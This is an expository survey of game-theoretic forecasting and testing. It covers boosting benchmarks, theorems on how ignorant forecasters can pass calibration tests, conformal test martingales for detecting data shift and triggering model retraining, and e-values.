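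In the other data set, 35% of the outcomes are coin tosses and the rest follow a noisy linear rule, so the condition for weak-to-strong boosting fails. Gradient boosting had a Brier score of 0.193 and the Defensive Booster 0.197, while the weak-to-strong methods scored between 0.247 and 0.296. The proven guarantee is much weaker than this result, since with its constants the Defensive Booster's average loss over 3,000 rounds could still exceed that of the best combination by about 0.1.

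The researchers also used four public data sets in their recorded order. These are the average Brier scores:

| Data | Defensive Booster | Gradient boosting | Best weak-to-strong method | Combination of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.0800 | 0.0791 | 0.1026 | 0.0790 |
| Electricity prices | 0.0772 | 0.1516 | 0.1007 | 0.1006 |
| Flight delays | 0.2094 | 0.2094 | 0.2354 | 0.2094 |
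| Office occupancy | 0.0071 | 0.0159 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |

The Defensive Booster was clearly best on two data sets and about level with its rivals on the other two, and the methods with 100 learners took 20 to 66 times as long per round. On three further data sets with numerical outcomes, its squared error was 17% to 29% below that of gradient boosting. This evidence is far broader than Vovk's 2004 test of K29, which used a single benchmark. But the comparison left out kernel methods like K29, and tuning the rivals to each data set might have narrowed the gap on the two data sets where the Defensive Booster was clearly best.

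A second version of the algorithm gives both guarantees on every stretch of consecutive rounds, so Forecaster competes with whichever combination was best in that stretch. It runs 16 to 20 learners on these data, and it improved both the Brier score and the classification error on three of the four data sets. On a benchmark of insect-sensor readings with deliberate shifts in the distribution, it improved on the basic version for four of the five kinds of shift and roughly tied on the fifth. Its theoretical guarantees are weak for short stretches. For example, if the January rule stops working in February, the bound for those 28 days is too large to be useful.

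## What a passed test shows, 1998 to 2026

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, and defensive forecasting passes many other tests whatever the outcomes. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore pass these tests, so a pass is not evidence of knowledge. Because a good record usually persuades people that a forecaster knows something, anyone who hires a forecaster for passing such a test may be misled.

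### Any test that accepts the truth

The objection also applies to most of the tests that could replace calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered every test that uses a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes and accepts the truth. A test accepts the truth if a forecaster who announces the actual probabilities of the process behind the data passes with high probability, whatever that process is. Sandroni showed that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass any such test with the same probability on every sequence.

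A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a test that accepts the truth with high probability. If each day is either wet or dry, there are 1,024 possible ten-day records. Suppose the tester lists 51 that look suspicious, such as perfect alternation. If the actual record is on the list, the tester multiplies the ten probabilities that Forecaster gave to the actual outcomes and fails him if the product is below 0.05/51. A forecaster who gives the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, because at most 51 records can fail him and each has a probability below 0.05/51. A forecaster who always says 1/2 gives each record a probability of 1/1,024, which is just below 0.05/51, so he fails on every listed record. But Forecaster can choose his daily forecasts as if each listed record had probability 0.001 and the other 973 records shared the remaining 0.949. He then passes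 on all 1,024 records.

The general proof uses the minimax theorem, as Hart's proof for calibration does. A Forecaster who knew Reality's probabilities could pass by announcing them, because the test accepts the true probabilities. The theorem then implies that some randomized strategy passes against every Reality.

Later results apply to tests with no deadline. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, allow the tester to reject Forecaster at any time, as long as the rejection depends only on the outcomes and forecasts so far. An ignorant forecaster can still pass with a probability as close as he likes to an informed forecaster's. Eran Shmaya extended the result to practically any test that compares an infinite sequence of forecasts with the outcomes.

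Keeping the test secret does not help much either. Any strategy Forecaster uses would fail some test on some sequence. But Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) proved in *A nonmanipulable test* that if he knows the odds with which the tester picks each test, he has a strategy that will probably pass, whatever the sequence.

### Asking for forecasts that nobody will need

One way out is for the tester to ask Forecaster for his whole theory before the first day, including what he would forecast after every possible past, instead of only daily forecasts. The tester can then use a forecast such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after" even if tomorrow is dry.

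Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, built the first test of this kind that defeats every randomizing forecaster. It uses a Lusin set, an uncountable set of sequences that shares only countably many members with any topologically small set. (A set is small if the second player in the game Belot used can always steer the sequence out of it.) Dekel and Feinberg start from a test that accepts each theory only on a small set of sequences to which the theory gives probability one. Their test also fails Forecaster if the sequence is in the Lusin set, unless his theory gave that exact sequence a positive probability.

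This adds at most countably many sequences, each of probability zero, to those on which the true theory fails, so the true theory still passes. But however Forecaster randomizes, his possible theories average to a single distribution, which can give positive probability to only countably many individual sequences. He is certain to fail on every other sequence in the Lusin set.

The proof that such a set exists assumes the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Mathematicians can neither prove nor refute this hypothesis from the standard axioms. Another drawback is practical, since no researcher can work out whether Forecaster passes if he says 1/2 every day and it stays dry on exactly every third day.

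Olszewski and Sandroni's 2009 test avoids both problems. The tester lists countably many sequences, for example all those in which it eventually stops raining for good. Here is a version that wrongly rejects the truth at most once in 32 times:

1. For the ith sequence on the list, the tester finds the smallest t for which Forecaster's theory gives a probability of at most 1/2^(i+5) to the weather following that sequence for t days and departing from it later.
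2. Forecaster fails if the weather does this for any sequence on the list.

The probabilities add up to at most 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + …, which is 1/32. Suppose the first sequence on the list is endless dry weather. Then t is 6 for a forecaster who always says 1/2, so he fails if the first six days are dry and it rains later.

Randomizing doesn't help Forecaster pass, because t is finite for every theory. Whatever mixture he uses, some length of drought exceeds t for 99% of the theories he might draw, and all of those theories would fail if rain followed a drought of that length.

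The test depends on forecasts that Forecaster never has to use. Suppose the first five days are dry, day 6 is wet, and two forecasters both say 1/2 every day. The first would have said 1/2 whatever the weather, while the second would have been certain of permanent drought if the first six days had been dry. The second forecaster's theory therefore gives endless drought a probability of 1/64, so his t is only 5 and he fails on day 6. The first does not, although their forecasts were identical. This violates Dawid's prequential principle, and Olszewski and Sandroni had shown that a tester who wants to catch an ignorant forecaster must violate it, unless there is some other restriction.

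Even if the tester sees the whole theory, an ignorant forecaster can still pass a test that has to declare a pass after finitely many days. The tester can therefore fail a forecaster within a finite time but can never certify one.

How much this achieves depends on the forecaster's attitude to risk. Suppose a client pays him 1 for his theory and charges a penalty of 10 if it fails. An informed forecaster who fails 5% of the time expects to gain 0.5. An ignorant forecaster expects the same from a test he can manipulate. Under Olszewski and Sandroni's test, his worst case is a loss of 9, so he refuses the contract if he judges it by the worst case. He accepts if he judges it by his expected gain and thinks his chance of failing is below 10%.

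For any finite list of processes that might produce the data, an ignorant forecaster can choose his theory so that he will almost certainly pass under all of them. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that he is likely to fail. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2006) also shows that he can keep up a false reputation for any chosen number of rounds, whatever test the tester uses.

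### Restricting the forecaster

A tester who knows something about the process can rule out some theories in advance, so the test need not accept every possible truth. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) allows only theories under which the outcomes are exchangeable. Under this restriction, a test that uses only the actual forecasts and outcomes can tell informed from uninformed forecasters, but only with an infinite record. With a finite record, the tester can estimate the underlying frequency as accurately as she likes and still be unable to tell them apart. The need for an infinite record depends on which theories the tester rules out, since Olszewski and Sandroni found other mild restrictions under which bounded data are enough to expose false experts.

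Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, restrict Forecaster's computing power instead. For any deterministic forecaster, they choose a sequence in which he gives each outcome a probability of at most 1/2. Over ten days, he gives the whole sequence a probability of at most 1/1,024. If that sequence occurs, their test fails anyone who gave it a probability below 5%. A forecaster who gives the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, but the deterministic forecaster fails if Reality produces the sequence. The test takes somewhat more computing time than he uses. The same idea yields a single test that, once the record is long enough, every forecaster within a given limit on computing time fails on some sequence.

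Their second test treats the outcomes as a code for a whole number followed by its prime factors, such as 91, 13, 7. If the factors are correct, Forecaster fails unless he gave them a probability of at least 5% once the number was known. A forecaster who gives the true probabilities fails less than 5% of the time, because he fails only when something he gave less than 5% happens. But a forecaster who passes on every sequence must give at least 5% to the correct factors of every number. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing random outcomes from his forecasts, which would take at most 20 attempts on average. Fortnow and Vohra consider it unlikely that any efficient algorithm can factor large numbers, and much commercial cryptography relies on factoring being hard. A third test would require Forecaster to solve problems believed to be harder still.

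These tests don't need forecasts for events that never arise. Fortnow and Vohra go too far in concluding that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms. Their argument relies on outcomes that encode prime factors, and rainfall doesn't encode them. K29* needs only simple arithmetic, and it passes the kind of calibration test that people use in practice.

| Way out | Needs forecasts for events that never arise? | Main limitation |
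|---|---|---|
| Dekel and Feinberg | Yes | Assumes the continuum hypothesis, and the verdict may be impossible to work out |
| Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) | Yes | Can never certify a pass, and an ignorant forecaster may be unlikely to fail |
| *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* | No | Requires exchangeability and an endless record |
| Fortnow and Vohra | No | Catches only forecasters with limited computing power, on unusual sequences |

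### Two replies and a better test

Vovk and Shafer accept an ignorant pass as legitimate because, in their framework, good probabilities are numbers that resist every betting strategy. They accept that a forecasting strategy which succeeds whatever happens does not really predict, and suggest calling its forecasts "descriptions of the past". They also conclude that saying some unknown probability distribution governs a sequence has very little content, because forecasts can make any sequence look that way. A distribution specified fully in advance does have content, since the outcomes can discredit it.

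Perdomo and Recht similarly argue that the guarantee neither needs nor supports the belief that the past resembles the future. Passing a test therefore shows that the forecasts had a certain property over the rounds already played.

That property is enough for some users, such as an insurer whose total payout has to match the total implied by the forecasts, whether or not Forecaster understands the weather. An employer who wants to pay only for knowledge needs more, and a rival forecaster is more useful for this purpose than a more sophisticated test.

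Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, has two forecasters predict the same outcomes while a separate Skeptic bets against each. Suppose one says 70% every day and the other 60%. Each Skeptic bets that his forecaster is wrong in the direction of the other's number. Their capitals are multiplied as follows:

| | Skeptic against the 70% forecaster | Skeptic against the 60% forecaster | Product |
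|---|---|---|---|
| Wet day | 0.931 | 1.086 | 1.011 |
| Dry day | 1.161 | 0.871 | 1.011 |

The product of the two capitals therefore grows by 1.1% a day regardless of the weather. After 1,000 days it is about 64,000, so at least one Skeptic has multiplied his money by more than 250. If the first forecaster is reliable enough that his Skeptic's capital never exceeds 20, the other Skeptic has at least 3,200. So two forecasters can keep disagreeing only if at least one of them does badly against his Skeptic.

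The manipulability theorems don't apply here, because the verdict depends on a rival's forecasts as well as on Forecaster's own. An ignorant forecaster could still pass by copying a better-informed rival, so both should submit sealed forecasts. The method also needs a rival who is known to be reliable, because the Skeptics have nothing to bet on when two ignorant forecasters agree.

### Passing the test and misleading the client

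A forecaster who knows the probabilities can exploit a calibration test in another way. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024), a client trusts a forecaster as long as his forecasts stay calibrated, and the forecaster has his own interest in what the client does.

Suppose the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 80%, as in their rain example. The chance of rain is then 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one, and half of all days are wet. Now suppose a client can buy insurance that costs 0.60 and pays 1 if it rains, and Forecaster earns a commission on each sale. The client buys if the forecast is at least 60%.

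With honest forecasts, the client buys insurance on half of the days and gains an average of 0.20 on each. Forecaster does better by saying 60% after every wet day and half of the dry ones, and 20% after the rest. It rains on exactly 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, so he is calibrated. He now sells insurance on 75% of days, and the client's average gain falls from 0.10 a day to 0.

Jain and Perchet show that, in the long run, calibration permits only this kind of merging. Forecaster may pool days with different chances of rain if he announces the average chance for the pool. A forecaster who exaggerates, saying 100% after wet days and 0% after dry ones, fails the test. They assume that the penalty for failing outweighs anything he could gain by it.

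An ignorant forecaster can pass the test, but he can't guarantee himself any commission. He can't rule out that the days are tosses of a fair coin, and if they are, calibrated forecasts have to stay near 50%, where he sells no insurance.

The client can't detect the problem by calculating his regret. Always buying would have lost 0.10 a day and never buying would have gained nothing, so he has no regret against either. Jain and Perchet prove that clients who act on calibrated forecasts have no regret in general. They also show that an informed forecaster does at least as well as against these clients, and sometimes better, when facing a common type of client who ignores calibration and learns from the past payoffs of each action.

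A test of resolution would detect the scheme. When the forecast is 60% after a dry day, it rains only 20% of the time, so a Skeptic who remembers yesterday's weather can sell tickets at 0.60 and gain an average of 0.40 on each. The scheme works only because the calibration test does not take the previous day's weather into account.

### Forecasts of the distant future

All these tests settle each bet before the next forecast. Vovk listed this in 2006 as a serious limitation of his results on decisions. Running separate games side by side avoids the problem, but he wanted a cleaner solution.

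Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, lets Skeptic trade tickets before they mature. Every day, Forecaster announces probabilities for the whole future, and the probability of an event is the price of a ticket on it. Suppose that on Monday he gives a 30% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday he raises it to 50%. Skeptic can buy a ticket for 0.30 on Monday and sell it for 0.50 on Tuesday, which tests the forecast before Saturday. Skeptic's profit before the outcome is known depends only on how Forecaster revises his probabilities, so a forecaster who never revises them can't lose money until then.

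Vovk's theorem extends the argument about rivals. If two forecasters keep announcing probabilities for the whole future, one Skeptic who bets against both can ensure that either their forecasts converge or he gets infinitely rich against at least one of them. The forecasts converge in a strong sense, in which the largest difference between the two forecasters' probabilities, taken over all future events, shrinks to 0.

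David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a classical version in 1962. It covers only forecasters who each follow one fixed distribution, and one distribution must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the other. The conclusion holds only with probability one under a forecaster's own distribution. Vovk's version has none of these restrictions, and it gives Skeptic an explicit strategy. Whenever the forecasts differ enough, he buys tickets on the next m days, for a suitable m, and holds them until the outcomes are known. The product of his two capitals then grows, as it did with the forecasts of 70% and 60%.

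The result is purely asymptotic, so unlike the one-day version, it gives no figure such as 250 after 1,000 days. It also depends on the outcomes becoming known. If two forecasters disagree about events that are never settled, and neither changes his mind, Skeptic's capital stays at 1 forever. This limits the result for forecasts about the next century, which people have to use long before anyone can check them.

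### When the outcome depends on the forecast

Reality was always free to react to the forecasts, and the K29* guarantee holds even then. Comparisons with other strategies are less robust because, as Vovk warned, a regret bound evaluates those strategies on outcomes that Forecaster's own decisions helped to produce.

Regret calculated from recorded outcomes can be misleading. A shop owner stays closed on Mondays because he believes that no customers would come. Staying closed costs him 1 a week, or 52 a year. Nobody came on the recorded Mondays, so on those outcomes opening every Monday would have cost 104, and his regret against always opening is −52. But customers would have come if he had opened, and he would have lost nothing.

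In 2012 Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret, the difference between the player's actual loss and the loss the rival would have suffered if the player had followed it from the start. The shop owner's policy regret is 52.

Policy regret is much harder to keep small. Suppose that in one town, customers who find the shop closed on the first Monday never come back, while in another, those who find it open never come back. The owner doesn't know which town he is in, so either first move could lose him all his later business. No strategy can therefore guarantee that policy regret per round shrinks against an opponent with unlimited memory.

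If the opponent reacts only to the player's last few moves, the player can limit policy regret by dividing the T rounds into blocks and keeping to one decision within each block. The effect of his earlier decisions then wears off after the first few rounds of a block. Longer blocks mean fewer rounds are affected by earlier decisions, but they also leave fewer chances to learn. With blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds, policy regret grows like T^(2/3), even if the player sees only the loss of the option he chose. Ordinary regret grows like √T in that setting. Leaving constants aside, after 10,000 rounds policy regret is about 464 and ordinary regret is 100.

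Forecasts can also influence events even when no one makes decisions on Forecaster's behalf. Economists and sociologists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether anybody could accurately predict an election or a bank run if the public reacts to the prediction. Juan Carlos Perdomo answered in 2025 that accurate prediction, in the sense of outcome indistinguishability relative to a given set of tests, is always possible and computationally efficient, however the forecasts affect the outcomes.

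Perdomo also showed that such forecasts are often undesirable. Suppose a bank's customers react to a published forecast of a run. If the forecast is 5%, few people worry and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is 95%, most of them rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Both forecasts are correct, and both have an expected squared loss of 0.0475. Neither a calibration test nor a Skeptic's bets at the announced odds would favor the first. A forecaster who has always said 95% has a spotless record, but that record doesn't show that a forecast of 5% would have made a run unlikely.

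## Betting against the i.i.d. assumption, 2003 to 2026

Skeptic can also bet against an assumption about the data, without a forecaster. In 2003 Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alex Gammerman showed how he can test the i.i.d. assumption as the data arrive. The Reality-based approach usually rests on this assumption. Their method tests exchangeability, and since i.i.d. data are always exchangeable, evidence against exchangeability is also evidence against the i.i.d. assumption.

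### Betting on ranks

The i.i.d. assumption does not determine a fair price for Skeptic's tickets. Days can be i.i.d. with a 30% chance of rain or with a 70% chance, and no price for a ticket on rain is fair in both cases. Vovk (2019) points out in *Testing randomness* that if Skeptic sees all the data and his bets must be fair under every exchangeable distribution, his capital can never change.

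He gets around this by betting on how strange each new example looks:

1. A scoring rule gives every example so far, including the new one, a number for how strange it looks among the others. The order in which the examples arrived must not affect the scores.
2. Skeptic chooses a betting function f, which is never negative and has an average of 1 between 0 and 1.
3. He calculates the new example's p-value, p = (number of stranger examples + θ × number of equally strange ones)/n. Here n is the number of examples so far, the new one counts as equally strange to itself, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1.
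4. He multiplies his capital by f(p).

As in conformal prediction, exchangeability makes the new example equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Its p-value is then uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and independent of the earlier p-values. Skeptic therefore knows the fair odds for the p-values, though not for the examples, but he must base his bets only on the earlier p-values. Vovk and his colleagues call the resulting capital a conformal test martingale, because the p-values come from conformal prediction.

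For handwritten digits, Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, divide the distance to the most similar image of the same digit by the distance to the most similar image of a different digit. A 7 that looks like somebody else's 1 gets a high score. They also describe a simple family of betting functions, εp^(ε−1), which for ε = 0.5 gives

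f(p) = 0.5/√p.

If the new digit is the strangest of 100, its p-value is between 0 and 0.01. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies Skeptic's capital by 5. If the next p-value is 0.64, it multiplies his capital by 0.625, which leaves him with 3.125 times his starting capital. He gains whenever the p-value is below 0.25. The bet is fair because the area under the curve between 0 and 1 is 1.

Skeptic makes money with this function only if small p-values are too common, and exchangeability can fail in other ways. Suppose it rains on alternate days, starting with day 1, and a wet day counts as stranger than a dry one. The p-values then alternate between the lower and upper halves of the range, apart from a small overlap in the first days. Taken together they look uniform, so a Skeptic who always uses 0.5/√p loses about 18% of his capital a day in the long run. A Skeptic who starts with 1 and stakes everything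 on the alternation has 70 after eight days, because exchangeability makes all 70 orderings of four wet and four dry days equally probable. The same bettor turned 1 into 256 against a fair coin, because the fair coin is a more specific hypothesis and so easier to discredit.

### A test with no fixed end

Most statistical tests are designed for one look at a sample of fixed size. Someone who runs twenty independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Skeptic can check his capital after every example and stop whenever he likes, because Ville's theorem bounds the probability that his capital ever reaches a given level. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%, and for 100 times it is at most 1%.

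### Results on real data

The best-known test case is a set of 9,298 handwritten digits from US Postal Service zip codes. Researchers have long used it to compare learning algorithms whose guarantees assume i.i.d. data. Fedorova and colleagues also tested 6,435 satellite images. Vovk tested the records of 740 absences at a Brazilian courier company between 2007 and 2010. The table gives Skeptic's final capital, starting from 1, with the data in their original order:

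| Data | Betting method | Final capital |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Average over all the functions εp^(ε−1) | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Digits | Function fitted to the past p-values | 3.9 × 10⁸ |
| Digits | Functions εp^(ε−1) with a changing ε and pauses | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Satellite images | Average over all the functions εp^(ε−1) | 560 |
| Satellite images | Function fitted to the past p-values | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
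| Absences | Histogram of the past p-values | 100.5 |

Shuffling the examples makes them exchangeable, and after shuffling the final capital was about 0.01 on all three data sets.

After the first 1,000 satellite images, the average over the functions εp^(ε−1) had reduced Skeptic's capital to 0.013, while the fitted function had raised it to 3.7 × 10¹⁵. The average profits only when new examples look strange. It loses if, for instance, the noise in the images decreases over time, because new examples then look more typical than old ones and the p-values cluster near 1.

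Ville's theorem applies to a strategy that Skeptic fixes in advance. For the absences, Vovk reports that other settings often gave stronger results, including a capital of 3,447. A researcher who tries several settings should divide the capital among them. Even after a thousand attempts, the best result on the digits would still be at least 10¹⁵. The result on the absences is much less secure, since two attempts could cut the 100.5 to about 50.

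### Deciding when to retrain

A company that uses a trained model can run such a test on the incoming data and retrain the model when Skeptic's capital grows large. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Retrain or not retrain* with a model that predicts wine quality scores from chemical measurements. They trained it on 3,299 white wines and then gave it either 1,599 more white wines or 1,599 red ones.

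They split the training wines into three parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other two and ran a Skeptic first on the part left out and then on the new wines. A wine's score was its actual quality minus its predicted quality. Skeptic divided his money among an account that bets on high p-values, one that bets on low p-values and one that doesn't bet. At each step he pooled 1% of the money and divided it equally among the three accounts, so that he could switch quickly between bets. On the red wines, all three Skeptics' capital reached about 10⁷⁰. On the white wines, they lost money.

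If the company retrains when any of the three Skeptics reaches 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 3%. Vovk and colleagues recommend waiting until two have reached it. The expected number of Skeptics who falsely reach 100 is at most 0.03, so the probability that at least two do is at most 1.5%.

The delay before an alarm depends on the model and the score. In a second experiment with 1,000 red wines, the median delay was 55 wines with a neural network, 70 with a random forest and 156 with a support vector machine. With a score that ignored the sign of the support vector machine's error, the median delay rose to 720, and at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm.

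A long run of exchangeable data also weakens the test, because Skeptic loses money by betting against exchangeability while it holds. In simulations with a million such examples, his median capital fell to 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. If the data changed at that point, he would first have to win all of that back. One remedy, the CUSUM procedure, raises an alarm when the capital is c times its lowest earlier value. Its guarantee is weaker, because with exchangeable data the expected time until a false alarm is at least c examples, but the probability of ever raising one can be far above 1/c.

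Another remedy, in Szabadváry's *Betting on Moments* (2026), is to average five strategies, one of which never bets, so the capital can't fall below a fifth of its starting value. Szabadváry also adds bets on the spread of the p-values to the usual bets on their average. When red wines followed white ones, this reduced the median delay from 165 wines to 141 at a threshold of a million, but only from 86 to 83 at a threshold of 100, although the final capital in a related experiment grew by a factor of more than 10⁷. The improvement is therefore small for retraining. During the delay, the model's average error was about 0.81 points on the quality scale, compared with 0.49 for white wines.

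Someone who retrains a model also needs to know which data to keep. *Retrain or not retrain* leaves this question open but suggests running the test backwards from the latest data until it detects a change. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) uses conformal p-values to calculate a range of likely dates for the change, without assuming anything about the distributions before and after it. If the record is long, the method almost certainly rules out a date that differs from the true one by a fixed fraction of the record's length.

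*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) considers a model that keeps adapting to the data it receives and supplies the scores used to monitor it. Changes in the model can then make the scores non-exchangeable even if the data have not changed, so an alarm may be due to a change in either.

### What an alarm does and does not say

If Skeptic multiplies his capital by 10¹⁸, either the data were not exchangeable or something extremely improbable happened, and by Cournot's principle we dismiss the second possibility. We can't tell from the capital alone how exchangeability failed.

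*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) separates two ways the i.i.d. assumption can fail for the postal digits. The mix of digits can change, or images of the same digit can begin to look different, as when people change how they write their 7s. Skeptic tests for the second by ranking each image only among earlier images of the same digit, so the mix of digits doesn't affect the p-values. He tests for the first by giving all images of the same digit the same score. The product of the two capitals is also a fair test, so the evidence splits exactly into two factors. The test for changed shapes reached about 10¹⁰, and the test for a changed mix exceeded the 10¹⁸ of the general test, so a changing mix of digits is enough to explain the original result.

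With a better score for the shapes, the product reached 5.2 × 10⁴³. Vovk admits to some "data snooping" in choosing the betting parameters because they did reasonably well on these digits.

After an alarm, Forecaster may only need a different assumption about Reality, because an alarm is not a sign that Reality is hostile. A sequence that alternates between rain and no rain is not exchangeable, but it is perfectly predictable. The white wines followed by the red ones amount to two random samples, and a model trained on red wines could predict the second.

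Some changes in the data also do not make a model's predictions worse. One version of the wine experiment scored each wine by the distance from its measurements to those of the nearest training wine, ignoring quality. This version raised the alarm soonest, after a median of 29 red wines, but it would also raise the alarm if the model predicted the unfamiliar wines well and did not need retraining.

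### What a low capital fails to establish

If Skeptic stays poor, the data may still be far from i.i.d., because he may have made the wrong bets, as he did on the first 1,000 satellite images. The score can also make a change undetectable by any bet. *Conformal Blindness* (Szabadváry, 2026) gives an example with two numbers, x and y, which both have a mean of 0 for the first 10,000 examples. On average, y is half of x. The score is the best one for predicting y from x, and depends only on how far y is from x/2.

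If both means then jump to 2, the expected y is 1 but the actual average is 2, and Skeptic ends with more than 10²⁵⁵. If instead the mean of x jumps to 20 and the mean of y to 10, the data form two separate clusters, but y is still on average half of x. The scores have the same distribution as before, so the p-values stay uniform and Skeptic gains nothing.

The test's failure to detect this jump does not harm prediction, since conformal ranges for y keep their coverage and width. But it matters to anyone who uses the test to check whether the data have changed at all. Adding a score that measures how unusual x and y are in themselves would let the test detect this jump, though perhaps not others.

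### Testing by betting and e-values

Skeptic can test any statistical hypothesis this way. Shafer, in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), proposed that researchers report how much money a bet against the hypothesis made. His paper appeared in 2021 as "Testing by betting", with comments from other statisticians. Others call such a result an e-value, a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Skeptic's capital is an e-value whenever he chooses to stop.

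Researchers can average e-values for the same hypothesis, and multiply them if each new bet is fair given the earlier results. If a bet in one study turns 1 into 4 and a bet in a follow-up turns 1 into 6, reinvesting the winnings gives 24. The multiplication is valid even if the first result prompted the second study.

E-values also let researchers choose the significance level after seeing the data. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) illustrates this result, due to Peter Grünwald, with two treatments for the same disease, only one of which turns out to have worrying side effects. Mistakenly approving that one would do more harm, so it should have to meet a stricter standard, but nobody knew about the side effects beforehand. Suppose a mistaken approval at level α does 1/α units of harm. If researchers approve only when the e-value is at least 1/α,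 the harm never exceeds the e-value, so the expected harm is at most 1 however they choose α. With p-values, they could set α equal to p, making the harm 1/p, which has an infinite expected value.

A p-value can be turned into an e-value with a betting function, but there are many to choose from. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, objects that the one Shafer displays, 1/√p − 1, has no justification. The natural choice for Greenland is −ln p, which is also a fair bet. The three functions give different results:

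| p-value | 0.5/√p | 1/√p − 1 | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 30.6 | 6.9 |

Greenland is right that the number means little without a reason for the bet. Choosing the bet in advance makes the result valid, but the number will be large only if the bet suits the way the hypothesis is wrong.

The same functions help a gambler who has lost his winnings. By Ville's theorem, the reciprocal of his highest capital is a valid p-value. If his capital peaked at 10,000 and he then lost nearly everything, the function 0.5/√p still gives him 50. He can secure this amount during play by dividing his money among accounts that stop betting at different levels. A 2010 working paper from the Game-Theoretic Probability and Finance project covers this kind of insurance.

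### The cost in power

The most common objection to e-values is that they have less power, meaning they are less likely to detect a false hypothesis. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) says this is typically true, but argues that the ease of combining e-values often justifies the loss.

A conventional test of whether a coin favours heads, at the 5% level with 10,000 tosses, rejects fairness at 5,083 or more heads. A Skeptic who stakes a constant fraction of his capital on heads needs at least 5,123 heads to end with 20 times his starting capital, even if he chooses the best fraction. But he can stop as soon as he reaches that amount, which may be long before the last toss.

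The conventional test is itself a bet, though. Skeptic can stake everything on getting at least 5,083 heads, which pays about 20.2 if it happens and nothing otherwise. According to *Bentkus-type asymptotic e-values* (2026), all-or-nothing bets of this kind maximize power in the traditional sense. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) likewise treats e-values as ordinary tests on a different scale, and argues that Skeptic can check his results along the way without losing power. He can do this with Ville's recipe, keeping his capital equal to the current probability of at least 5,083 heads divided by its probability at the start. If 2,560 of the first 5,000 tosses are heads, he has 5.3 and may stop there. If he continues to the end, he reaches the same verdict as the conventional test.

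This reply holds only for a researcher who knows the final sample size and significance level in advance. With 5,082 heads, the all-or-nothing bettor has no capital left, while the Skeptic who staked a constant fraction still has 2.8. If the required capital turns out to be 21 instead of 20, the all-or-nothing bet can never succeed. *Bentkus-type asymptotic e-values* therefore proposes bets between the two extremes.

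A Skeptic who tests exchangeability has a further disadvantage because he may bet only on p-values. Vovk proves that, for N yes-or-no outcomes, this restriction reduces his capital by at most a factor of N. If an event chosen in advance has a probability of at most one in a billion under every exchangeable distribution, and it happens within 1,000 outcomes, some strategy that bets on p-values multiplies his capital by at least a million. Such a loss is tolerable when the evidence is this strong, but a factor of 1,000 would wipe out a result like the one for the absences.

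Skeptic can recover some power by lowering the threshold, because Ville's bound is usually loose. His expected capital is 1, and the bound is exact only if he always finishes with either exactly the threshold amount or nothing. Suppose he has 22 on average when he passes a threshold of 20, and 0.3 on average when he never does. The probability of a false alarm is then about 3.2%, rather than the 5% that Ville's bound allows. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) uses this difference to calculate lower thresholds for the exchangeability test by simulation. With these thresholds, the false-alarm rate is about the planned level if Skeptic commits to 200 examples, but higher if he keeps testing.
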